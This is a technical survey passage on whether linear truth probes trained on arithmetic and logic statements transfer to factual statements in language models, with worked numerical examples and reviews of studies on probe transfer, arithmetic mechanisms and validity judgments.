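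The second explanation is harder to support because the researchers removed the general direction before searching for specific ones. The specific directions they tested are therefore perpendicular to the general direction and cannot add up to it. If the general direction is a sum, its parts must be other domain-specific directions that overlap with it, and the steering test did not include those.

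## What failed transfer and successful joint training can show

Azizian and colleagues take poor transfer between tasks as evidence that the tasks share no truth direction. Ying and colleagues call this inference flawed, because a general direction can exist even if a probe misses it and fails on a new domain. They take a single probe that works on all their domains as evidence that a general direction exists. A calculation with three directions shows how both inferences can go wrong.

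### A shared direction that the probe mostly misses

Let g, s_A and s_F be perpendicular directions of length 1. True and false statements differ along g in both arithmetic and facts, along s_A only in arithmetic, and along s_F only in facts. Suppose that the average true activation minus the average false one is

δ_A = g + 3s_A in arithmetic and δ_F = g + 3s_F in facts,

and that individual statements scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

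A probe of length 1 gives true statements a higher average score than false ones, by an amount d. If we draw one true and one false statement at random, the difference between their scores has mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2. With normally distributed scores, the chance that this difference is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The difference-of-means probe for arithmetic points along δ_A, which has length √(1² + 3²) = √10. On arithmetic, d is √10, or 3.16, and the AUROC is Φ(2.24) = 0.99. On facts, only g contributes to the dot product of δ_A and δ_F, so d = 1/√10 = 0.32 and the AUROC is Φ(0.22) = 0.59. The probe for facts points along δ_F, and its cosine similarity to the arithmetic probe is 1/(√10 × √10) = 0.1.

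Two domains can share a truth feature even when probes score almost perfectly in their own domain, score close to chance in the other and are almost perpendicular. Here, a probe along g alone has d = 1 and an AUROC of Φ(0.71) = 0.76 in both domains. The arithmetic probe gives g little weight because s_A separates true from false arithmetic statements three times as widely. More arithmetic data would not improve transfer, since with equal noise in every direction this is already the best linear probe for arithmetic, and the arithmetic labels contain no information about which direction transfers.

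In practice, transfer scores also depend on the choice of probe and prompt, which has nothing to do with whether a shared feature exists. Bhandari and colleagues trained several probes for Gemma-2-2b-it on the same trivia questions and tested them on PopQA. Logistic regression did no better than chance, another linear method reached 0.56, and a non-linear probe reached 0.65. Poulis and colleagues found that arithmetic probes transferred noticeably better to facts when the prompt asked the model to judge the statement. A researcher who tried only one probe or one prompt might have reported that nothing transfers.

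### A joint probe with nothing to share

If we remove g and lengthen the specific parts to √10, each domain is as easy to separate as before. The differences are then √10·s_A in arithmetic and √10·s_F in facts, and the two domains share no component.

A difference-of-means probe trained on both domains averages the two differences. Without g, the average points halfway between s_A and s_F. Along that direction, each domain has a separation of √10/√2 = 2.24, and the AUROC is Φ(1.58) = 0.94 on both. With g, the average is g + 1.5s_A + 1.5s_F, which has length √5.5. The separation in each domain is then 5.5/√5.5 = 2.35, and the AUROC is Φ(1.66) = 0.95. The gap between 0.94 and 0.95 is too small for any realistic experiment to determine whether g exists.

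Testing the joint probe on a third, unseen domain can distinguish the two cases. Suppose this domain's true and false statements differ by g + 3s_H, where s_H is perpendicular to the other directions. The joint probe can separate them only through g, so d = 1/√5.5 = 0.43 and the AUROC is Φ(0.30) = 0.62. If g is absent from all three domains, the AUROC is 0.50. Transfer from arithmetic alone also differs between the two cases (0.59 and 0.50), but joint training widens the gap because the domain-specific parts partly average out. The same calculation gives the following AUROCs for other numbers of training domains.

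| Training domains | Training domains, g present | Training domains, g absent | Held-out domain, g present | Held-out domain, g absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 41 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

If a shared direction exists, the held-out score should rise towards 0.76 as researchers add training domains. A rising score is therefore better evidence of one than any single score in the grid.

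Unrelated domains interfere with each other more as their number grows, but a joint probe can still succeed on many of them if true and false statements are far enough apart in each. Success on many training domains is therefore not always enough evidence that the domains are related. If the true and false averages were 10 apart in each of ten unrelated domains, a joint probe would have d = 10/√10 = 3.16 and score 0.99 on all ten. Ying and colleagues trained and tested their joint probe on ten datasets, and many of its scores were close to 1.

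By Ying and colleagues' definition, the joint probe's direction is domain-general because it separates true from false in many domains. The direction halfway between s_A and s_F would also qualify, although it is only a sum of two unrelated parts. Ying and colleagues allow that their universal directions might be such sums. Anyone who starts from formal labels needs to know whether such a direction works in a domain outside the training data, and they can't learn that from a test on the training domains.

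*Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) raises the same problem for image tasks. A set of directions trained on ten datasets worked on all ten, but the researchers recognized that this could simply result from training on all ten. They retrained the set on photographs of aircraft alone and then on textures alone. Each version did better on its own dataset than the other version did, and the researchers concluded that training picks up a mixture of shared and specific features.

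### Why the two main results are compatible

Azizian and colleagues report failure when they left one task out of training, while Ying and colleagues report success when they trained on every domain. When Azizian and colleagues also trained on every task, their joint probe did nearly as well as the specialized ones, so the two groups' results agree where their tests match. Ying and colleagues don't report results for their all-domain probe with one domain left out. Their nearest equivalent is a test of transfer from ordinary statements to sycophantic replies, where the AUROC for the 70-billion-parameter chat model was only 0.62.

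Both results can occur in one model. In the six-domain row of the table, with g present, the joint probe scores 0.87 on the domains it was trained on and 0.67 on the seventh, where a specialized probe would score 0.99. The relevant comparison for a shared direction is between 0.67 and 0.50, so the large drop from 0.99 that Azizian and colleagues would see is not evidence against one.

Their attempt to build the seventh probe from the other six would fail here too. By symmetry, the best weighted sum of the six probes weights them equally, so choosing the weights with labels from the seventh domain would still give only 0.67. The seventh direction lies outside the span of the others, as they conclude for their own tasks, even though all seven domains share g.

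### Comparing probes by angle

Researchers often use the angle between probes as evidence for claims about shared features. Measuring that angle with ordinary cosine similarity can mislead because it also counts dimensions along which activations barely vary, so Ying and colleagues weight it by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data.

Two probes with an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.1 can have outputs that are almost perfectly correlated or almost uncorrelated, depending on how activations vary. The invented probes a = (1, 3, 0) and b = (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.1, as in the worked example. If activations vary independently, with a variance of 1 along the first dimension and 0.0001 along each of the other two, then aᵀΣb = 1, while aᵀΣa and bᵀΣb are both 1 + 9 × 0.0001 = 1.0009. The weighted similarity is therefore 1/1.0009 = 0.999, and the probes are almost interchangeable.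 In the worked example, where noise is equal in every direction, the weighted similarity is only 0.18.

Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit to the weighted similarities explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Ying and colleagues argue that the modest correlation Azizian and colleagues found between angle and transfer reflects the limits of ordinary cosine similarity. This weakens the argument based on angles, but it doesn't affect the transfer scores, which Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

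A follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explains why the fit is so close. Let s be the separation between true and false scores on the target domain, divided by the spread within each group. This is the same quantity as d above. AUROC is Φ(s/√2), and when a probe trained on the target separates it very widely, the weighted similarity is close to

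s / √(4 + s²).

Both rise steeply around s = 0 and then level off, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The R² stayed above 0.93 across three models, several layers and 24 datasets, some of them about gender or general language tasks instead of truth. With ordinary cosine similarity, R² fell as low as 0.06. The relationship was weaker for difference-of-means probes, with an R² of 0.79.

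The proof also shows that the weighted similarity is another way of expressing s, so it can predict a transfer score but not explain it. A low value could mean that the two domains share nothing, or that they share g and the probe gave it little weight. Computing the similarity also requires a probe trained on labeled examples from the target domain, which don't exist for claims that nobody can label. The follow-up suggests that a search without labels, like that of Burns and colleagues, might find the missing direction, but does not test this.

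Some researchers still infer separate features from ordinary angles. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that difference-of-means directions for three datasets had cosine similarities of about 0.12, and suggest that different types of hallucination have different geometries. Their own small pilot makes this reading doubtful, because it found almost perpendicular directions even though the subject matter stayed the same. Using only TruthfulQA, they fitted one direction to answers supplied with the questions and another to answers the model had generated. The two directions had a cosine similarity of −0.095, and the first did no better than chance on the generated answers, with an AUROC of 0.48.

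### A probe that ranks answers backwards

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on TruthfulQA failed to transfer to HaluEval. They gave models questions with right or wrong answers already supplied, and trained probes to tell the two apart. The TruthfulQA probe scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, depending on the model, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.99. The directions learned from the two datasets had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08.

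Cho and colleagues conclude that the correctness signal is present in HaluEval but lies along a different direction. The low scores show that the two directions are related, since an unrelated direction would score 0.50. They are also another example of how the angle between directions can be misleading, because a cosine of −0.08 would lower the AUROC only to about 0.43 if noise were equal in every direction.

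The score of 0.99 is weaker evidence that the models represent correctness on HaluEval. GPT-2, the smallest model tested, with 124 million parameters, scored 0.98 on HaluEval but only 0.58 on science questions and 0.55 on common-sense ones. Since such a weak model scored so high, the probes may be detecting how HaluEval's wrong answers are written. A refitted probe shows that the labels can be predicted from the activations, but not that the activations represent correctness.

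Cho and colleagues then tried joint training. They describe the test as leave-one-out, training on three datasets and testing on another, so the gains are on held-out datasets. The AUROCs in the table are averages over SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to verify).

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three datasets, target left out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
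| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This is better evidence for a shared direction than a joint probe's success on its own training domains. But the average leaves out HaluEval, where transfer had failed most badly, so we don't know whether joint training would have fixed it. The comparison also changes both the kind and the amount of training data. Cho and colleagues report single-dataset transfer only from TruthfulQA, which consists of common misconceptions. A probe trained on science questions alone might have done well on common-sense ones, in which case much of the gain would come from adding one similar dataset. All the datasets involve questions or claims in ordinary language, and none is arithmetic or logic.

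A simpler comparison in the same work avoids this problem because it keeps the training data fixed. For Qwen2-7B, a probe trained on all 3,584 dimensions of the TruthfulQA activations scored 0.50 on science questions and 0.47 on common-sense ones. When Cho and colleagues restricted the probe to the five directions that varied most closely with the TruthfulQA labels, the scores rose to 0.64 and 0.61. The TruthfulQA data therefore contained enough information to find a direction that transferred, even though the first probe had not found one.

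### What a held-out test needs

Leaving a domain out of training is a good test of generalization only if that domain differs enough from the training data. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained to detect lies about one kind of fact had an AUROC of 1.000 on other kinds, in all six combinations. But the prompts shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned it. A stricter test would change both the subject and the format of the lies.

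The score should also be compared with a stronger baseline than 0.5. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested several methods for predicting whether a model's answers were correct, including on datasets left out of training. With one exception, none did better on unfamiliar data than a simple method based on the probability the model gave its answer. A held-out AUROC of 0.62 would indicate that something transfers, but this might only be the model's confidence.

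*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of probes that detect questions with missing information, combines many of the necessary checks. The researchers test every pair of domains in both directions, then train a pooled probe on all domains but one, leaving out each in turn. They also measure the angle between directions fitted to two halves of the same dataset, which shows how far apart two estimates of one direction can be by chance. They set a decision rule for each analysis before running it, to avoid choosing a convenient interpretation afterwards.

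A probe trained on formal labels has to be tested on a held-out factual domain. Adding more formal domains might not bring the probe closer to g, because arithmetic, logic and code could share a feature that facts lack, such as a sign that a calculation went wrong. Suppose that each formal domain's true and false statements differ by g + 2f + √5·s_k, where f is the direction of this shared feature and s_k is specific to the domain. True and false statements in each domain are as easy to separate as before, and the s_k average out as researchers add domains, but f does not. The joint probe approaches g + 2f, and its AUROC on facts levels off at Φ(1/√10) = 0.62 instead of rising to 0.76. Its AUROC on held-out formal domains would be high throughout, approaching 0.94.

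## Arithmetic statements compared with recalled facts

Poulis and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a probe trained on arithmetic works on facts. They trained probes on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" and applied them unchanged to statements about where cities are, then tested transfer from cities to equations. How well the probes transferred depended on the layer, the wording of the prompt and the number of steps needed to check a statement.

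### Nine tasks

| Task | What the model must do | Example (all true) | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | "The city of Paris is in France" | 1,594 |
| F1 | Recall one fact and apply a "not" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia" | 1,594 |
| F2 | Recall two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 1,594 |
| F3 | Count over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" | 2,000 |
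| F4 | Count over five cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | 2,000 |
| F5 | Count twice over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston | 2,000 |
| A1 | One operation | "37 + 15 = 52" | 1,000 |
| A2 | Two operations | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" | 1,000 |
| A3 | Three operations | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" | 1,000 |

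The six factual tasks require the same knowledge of city locations, so the harder ones add steps but not more obscure facts. The equations use whole numbers from 1 to 99 and the four basic operations, with division only where the result is a whole number. Half the statements in each task are true.

The false results are off by 1 to 10 in either direction, which makes them hard to detect by size alone, but a probe could still detect most of them from the last digit. In addition and multiplication, the last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the result. Of the 20 possible shifts, only +10 and −10 leave that digit unchanged. A probe that detected only wrong last digits would therefore catch nine in ten false equations and have an AUROC of about 0.95.

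Poulis and colleagues tested four chat models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b), focusing on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they trained a separate logistic regression probe at every layer on 70% of the statements and tested it on the rest.

### Arithmetic truth appears later

In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe for F0 was almost perfect from layer 4. The probes for F1, F2 and F3 also became almost perfect in early to middle layers. True and false statements became separable in much later layers for equations and the harder counting tasks, F4 and F5.

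*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar delay for answer correctness. Its probes, trained to predict whether a model's own calculations were right, stayed near chance until about layer 15. Their accuracy then rose sharply and settled between 80% and 90% in the final layers.

Because of this delay, an experiment at a single layer can be misleading. At layer 8, a probe for city statements can score almost perfectly while a probe for equations has little to learn from. If the equation probe then failed on cities, the model might not yet have evaluated the equations, so the failure would not show that arithmetic and facts have separate truth features. Bürger and colleagues' criterion for choosing a layer doesn't solve this problem, because it peaked at different layers for different tasks.

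The probe directions also changed with depth. For F0 to F3, they shifted sharply in the middle layers and then stayed similar across later layers. The directions for equations and the harder counting tasks stabilized less.

### From equations to cities

At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual tasks. A probe trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly.

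The 0.96 result extends the evidence from number comparisons, because judging "37 + 15 = 53" requires calculation as well as comparison. The probe also cannot have relied only on last digits, since these would not help it classify statements about cities. City statements and equations share almost no vocabulary, so the probe must have picked up something that the model represents in both.

Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Poulis and colleagues describe transfer between tasks as largely confined to F0, F1 and F2 when the model reads the bare statements, so probes trained on cities did not transfer well to equations. This asymmetry helps anyone who starts with formal labels, and it is compatible with a shared truth direction.

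To see how, return to the invented example with a shared direction g and two domain-specific directions, s_A and s_F. Suppose that the differences between the true and false averages are now

δ_A = 2g + s_A in arithmetic and δ_F = 3g + 10s_F in facts,

with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The difference-of-means probe for arithmetic separates true from false facts by 6/√5 = 2.68, which gives an AUROC of 0.97. The probe for facts separates true from false equations by only 6/√109 = 0.57, for an AUROC of 0.66. Facts have a strong signal of their own, perhaps how closely a city and a country are associated, and it dominates any probe trained on them. Arithmetic has little besides g, so the arithmetic probe stays close to g. The cosine similarity between the two probes is 0.26 whichever one comes first, so the angle can't reveal the asymmetry.

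### Asking whether the statement is correct

Poulis and colleagues then put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and took the activation at the final colon. In Llama-3.1-8B, the one-operation probe's AUROC on simple facts rose from 0.96 to 1.0. The two-operation probe, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96.

Including a question mattered more than how it was worded. The researchers also tried asking whether the statement was true or false, and whether the model could evaluate it. Probes trained with different questions had similar directions, but these had little in common with the directions from bare statements. One question asked about "the following arithmetic expression", even when the statement was about a city. Probes trained with it transferred less well to facts than those trained with the general questions.

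A probe trained on bare statements can't simply be reused on prompts that contain a question. For equations, such probes lost much of their accuracy in the layers where arithmetic truth first became readable, but they lost less in later layers.

Any added text might have had these effects, so the researchers ran two controls of the same length as the question. One began with the meaningless words "Green table running bright." and the other with "Read the following sentence.", and both ended in "Answer:". Both controls changed the probes' directions, but less than a question about correctness did, and neither reproduced the improvement in transfer.

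Further controls varied the end of the prompt. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Removing "Answer" but keeping the question produced directions close to those from bare statements. The change in the directions therefore depends on both the question and the cue to answer it.

One explanation is that the probe detects the model's upcoming reply. After "Answer:", the model is about to output a verdict such as "Yes" or "No", and its activation must contain that verdict whether the statement is about a sum or a city. A probe trained on equations could learn to read the verdict, and it would then work on statements about cities too. This would also explain why the question had little effect without the cue. Another possibility is that the question leads the model to evaluate the statement more fully. The controls don't distinguish between these explanations. If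 the first is right, the probe may add little to reading the reply itself.

In the Gemma models, the question improved transfer to simple facts mainly for probes trained on the counting tasks, F3 to F5. The gain from arithmetic appeared clearly only in the two Llama models, which come from one developer, so it might not appear in another company's model.

### Three cities, two operations

Probes did much worse on statements that take several steps to check. On counting over two cities, a probe trained on that task was almost perfect. On counting over five, a probe trained on that task reached an AUROC of only about 0.8, and a probe trained on two cities scored about 0.6.

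Poulis and colleagues also tested lists of three and four cities to find where performance fell. Almost all of the drop occurred between two and three cities. With two cities, the model can treat "exactly 2" as two separate facts, as in F2, without counting, but this shortcut doesn't work with three.

Arithmetic followed the same pattern. The probe trained on one-operation equations did well on new equations of that kind, worse on two-operation equations and worse again on three-operation ones. Training on two-operation equations did not fix this, as that probe reached only about 0.65 on three operations. Differences in subject matter can't explain the failure, because all the equations use the same symbols, kind of label and rules of arithmetic. The same decline appeared in the other three models. Transfer stayed poor for the harder factual tasks, whatever the prompt.

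Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions seem limited to statements that a model can assess mainly by recalling facts. But the models may also have been unable to tell whether the harder statements were true. The researchers did not compare the probes' scores with the models' own accuracy, leaving that to future work.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B with and without written reasoning. Their results suggest that such a model can calculate very little without writing anything down.

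| Task | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | under 1% | 66% |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 9% | 85% |
| Counting objects | 41% | 80% |

Their arithmetic problems are longer than A3, and producing an answer is harder than checking one. Still, if the model can't work out a result before the end of the statement, its activations don't encode a judgment of whether the statement is true, so a truth probe can't detect one.

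Probes may work on long calculations once the model splits them into steps of one operation each. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, probes trained on simple arithmetic questions were up to 85% accurate at predicting whether a model's intermediate results in GSM8K solutions were correct. This evidence is indirect because the probes predict whether a model's answers are correct rather than whether statements are true.

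One of the main advantages of formal statements is that a computer can label equations of any length, but a label is useful for training a truth probe only if the model's activations reflect it. Poulis and colleagues trained each arithmetic probe on 700 equations and gave it 4,096 adjustable weights, enough to fit 700 labels even when the activations contain no information about truth. A probe trained on equations too hard for the model could therefore learn mostly noise. This may be why the two-operation probe transferred so weakly from bare statements.

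### How models do arithmetic

The order in which a language model computes things helps explain both the delay and the difficulty limit. To reject "37 + 15 = 53" by calculation, the model has to work out 52 and then compare it with 53. Each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, so the comparison has to happen above the layer where 52 becomes available. A second operation that uses the first result pushes the comparison higher still, and a 32-layer model may not have enough layers to finish. Recalling that Paris is in France doesn't require this sequence of calculations.

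Models can also check a sum without calculating it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters to classify worked solutions to short word problems as valid or invalid. Some solutions contained a wrong sum, such as "5 + 8 = 16". Others contained the right sum but a wrong final answer, such as a sum of 13 followed by an answer of 16 apples.

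Bertolazzi and colleagues traced which components affected the verdict. All four models depended heavily on what the researchers call consistency heads, attention heads in the lower to middle layers that check whether the numbers in a solution match. The models did most of the arithmetic in higher layers, after this check. Adding activations from higher layers back into lower ones made the models much better at detecting errors.

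A probe in the middle layers could therefore learn whether numbers match instead of whether a calculation is right. In a worked solution, it could miss a mistake that appears in both the sum and the conclusion. The bare equations in A1 contain the result only once, so there is no match to check, which may be another reason why their truth becomes readable only in later layers.

The calculation may not produce one clean result either. Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models solve arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules instead of one general procedure. As an invented example, one rule might make results between 45 and 60 more likely, another might do the same for results that end in 2, and a third for even results. None of these rules computes 37 + 15, but together they make 52 the most likely answer. A false equation could then break some rules and satisfy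 others. A probe could do well on equations by detecting a few of these violations, which would not help it classify statements about cities.

Other researchers describe the arithmetic geometrically, with numbers arranged along a helix. Position along the helix gives a number's size, and position around it can give the last digit. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested which arithmetic quantities models represent in such shapes and whether the models use these representations. Three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, added and multiplied numbers up to 99. The researchers examined quantities such as digits, carries and partial products at five layers of each model.

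The quantity was decodable in 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity, meaning that the average activation differed between its values by more than chance would produce. To test whether the model used a quantity, the researchers removed the variation along the directions occupied by the quantity's shape in activation space. They then compared the change in the correct answer's score with the change from removing random directions. About 42% of the 1,330 cases tested this way passed the researchers' threshold.

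A probe can also decode a quantity only because it follows from another one. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 comes from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit may be detecting the 21. Kumar and colleagues removed related quantities from the activations and fitted the shapes again. In 81% of cases, they attributed the shape to the related quantities. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all their tests.

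Some quantities that failed the causal test may still contribute to the answer. The test removed at most five directions, which reduced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, while removing all the directions that a probe had found reduced it by 12.6. The model may also hold the same information elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues did not probe for truth, and they took activations at the equals sign, before any answer. Their results still suggest caution about truth probes trained on equations, because such a probe has access to dozens of overlapping quantities that help separate true equations from false ones, and the model may not use all of them to judge whether an equation is true.

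### Recall or computation?

The results fit a divide between recall and computation better than one between formal and factual statements. Statements that count German cities are factual, but their truth becomes readable as late as that of equations, and probes detect it poorly. A probe trained on one-operation equations, which are formal, still works on statements about cities.

The division between recall and computation is not perfect either. The one-operation equations include products of two-digit numbers, many of which a model probably has not memorized. If all computed statements had a truth feature of their own, a probe trained on equations should also work on the harder counting tasks, but it did not, with or without the question about correctness.

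The most important factor may be whether the model has computed whether a statement is true by the layer and token where the probe takes its activation. The model does this early for a recalled fact, later for a single operation, and perhaps not at all for a chain of operations. If this is right, the boundary at three cities is specific to these small models and should move as models become more capable. Transfer should also improve if researchers train probes only on equations that the model can correctly classify as true or false. A simple test would be to sort the two-operation equations by whether the model classifies them correctly, then train one probe on each group.

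A broader comparison by Mehrafarin and Konstas suggests that computation differs between kinds of task. They studied 25 reasoning tasks in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, including arithmetic, logic, keeping track of moved objects and common-sense judgment. They had each model solve a question step by step and saved its activations along the way. They then ran the same question with an instruction to give only the answer, replaced the activation at the end of the prompt with a saved one, and recorded whether the model answered correctly. Their probes predict this outcome from the saved activation.

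Most probes transferred at least slightly, with AUROCs above 0.5 for 587 of the 600 pairs of different tasks in each model. In Llama, probes trained on arithmetic tasks averaged only 0.55 to 0.60 on the other kinds of reasoning, while transfer among those other kinds averaged 0.62 to 0.75. The three arithmetic tasks transferred best to one another. The need for computation can't by itself explain this difference, because some of the other tasks, such as logical deduction and tracking objects, also take several steps. The answer format might explain it, because only the arithmetic tasks had numbers as answers.

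These probes detect whether a point in a solution contains what the model needs to answer the question, not whether a statement is true. In Llama, only 17% of the saved activations led to a correct answer, although 69% of the step-by-step solutions ended in one. Many of the other activations must therefore have come from correct solutions, including some from points where everything the model had written was true.

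## Evidence from logic, mathematics and code

Computers can also label statements in logic, advanced mathematics and code as true or false. But most experiments in these domains train on factual statements, predict something other than truth, or stay within one formal domain, so they do not test whether a probe trained on formal statements works unchanged on factual ones.

### Three meanings of "logic"

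Researchers use "logic" for three kinds of material. A compound sentence negates or joins simpler ones, as in "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany." Its truth depends on geography as well as on the meaning of "and", so a computer can label it only if someone has already labeled the parts. A valid inference is an argument whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is false. A logical law is a sentence that is true whatever the facts are, such as "Paris is in France or Paris is not in France."

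Logical laws suit a truth probe best. A computer can label them without any factual data, and they are true in the same sense as a statement about Paris. Negating a law gives a statement that is always false, so matching falsehoods are easy to make. Arguments are less suitable because they are valid or invalid rather than true or false. Probes trained on the logical statements of Ying and colleagues, which include some textbook laws, transferred well to empirical claims, though a model could have memorized those laws.

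### From plain facts to compound sentences

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on affirmative facts and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. They did this for six topics, such as animal classes and chemical symbols, and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Successful topics, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
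| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat version | 6 |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.51 would pass this test, so passing it is weaker evidence than failing it. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, the four kinds of probe gave almost the same results. Bao and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the choice of probe.

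They then trained probes on affirmative and negated facts together and tested them on sentences that joined two of those facts with "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe succeeded by the same measure, and for three topics the probes did better on sentences with "and" than on those with "or".

A probe could pass this test even if the model ignored the word "and". Suppose each part is true with probability 0.71, independently of the other, so about half the joined sentences are true. The second part is then true in every true sentence and in 41% of the false ones. A probe that detected only whether the second part was true would have an AUROC of 0.79. The same shortcut works for "or" if each part is true with probability 0.29.

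The probes trained on plain facts also transferred to question answering. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that a probe rated more likely true than false. This raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, probes trained on plain facts generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. Simple, cleanly labeled statements can therefore be better training data than the target material. The simple statements here were factual, however, so this is only indirect evidence about training on formal ones.

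### Valid arguments and true conclusions

To judge whether an argument is valid, a model has to ignore whether the conclusion is true. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested how well ten models do this. They used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises about three categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had true conclusions and half had false ones. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly without writing out its reasoning.

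| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

Accuracy was 35 percentage points lower, on average, when the truth of the conclusion pointed to the wrong verdict.

Bertolazzi and colleagues compared two directions. The validity direction is the average activation just before the model answers "valid" minus the average just before it answers "invalid". The plausibility direction comes from a separate task, in which the model classifies the conclusions alone as true or false. In two models, the cosine similarity between these directions was 0.48 to 0.64, while the similarity between the validity direction and two control concepts was −0.17 to 0.13. In some late layers, adding the plausibility direction reversed many of the model's answers about validity, and adding the validity direction reversed many of its answers about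 truth.

Since "plausible" here means true, an overlap of this size would help a probe trained to detect valid arguments to classify facts. If the averages for true and false facts are 3 apart along the plausibility direction, and individual statements scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a probe along the plausibility direction has an AUROC of 0.98. A probe along a validity direction with a cosine similarity of 0.55 to the plausibility direction separates the averages by 1.65 and has an AUROC of 0.88. The overlap would also make the validity probe score invalid arguments too highly when their conclusions are true.

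The transfer might depend on a flaw in the models, which is that they judge validity partly by whether the conclusion is true. Across models and prompts, this influence was stronger when the validity and truth directions were more similar. A validity probe might therefore transfer best in models that are bad at logic, and worse as models improve. But when the models reasoned in writing, the influence fell from 35 points to 10 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 to 1 in Qwen3-14B, while across all the models the two directions stayed about as similar as before, which counts against this explanation.

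The similarity may also overstate what validity and plausibility share, because Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's verdicts instead of by their actual validity. If the test set had the same proportions as the full dataset, about 69% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B judged valid had true conclusions, compared with 35% of those it judged invalid. The validity direction would then partly reflect plausibility even if the model represented the two separately. This imbalance can't explain all of the similarity, which remained when written reasoning nearly removed the imbalance.

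Both directions may also partly represent a favorable verdict that the model is about to give. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, but the answers in the control tasks, which were about categories and harmfulness, do not mean "correct". Bertolazzi and colleagues did not train a probe on arguments and test it on facts, so it is still unknown whether such a probe would transfer.

### From inference to trivia, but not back

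Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested transfer from an inference task to factual questions. The task, MNLI, is to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It is only a rough stand-in for formal logic, because the sentences are ordinary English and people supplied the labels.

Gemma 3 27B first answered each item. The researchers then showed the model its answer, asked whether that answer was correct, and let the model answer again. They trained a probe to predict the model's yes or no from the activation at the line break right after the first answer, before the question about correctness. The 0.93 and 0.59 in the first row of the table therefore measure how well the probe predicts the model's verdict on its own answer, not how well it predicts truth. For MNLI, the researchers used only the 3,395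 "neutral" items, because the model rarely changed its answer on the others.

| What the probe predicts | Trained and tested on trivia | Trained and tested on inference | Inference to trivia | Trivia to inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict on its first answer | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| The same, for wrong first answers only | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Whether the second answer is correct | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
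| The same, where the model changed a wrong answer | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

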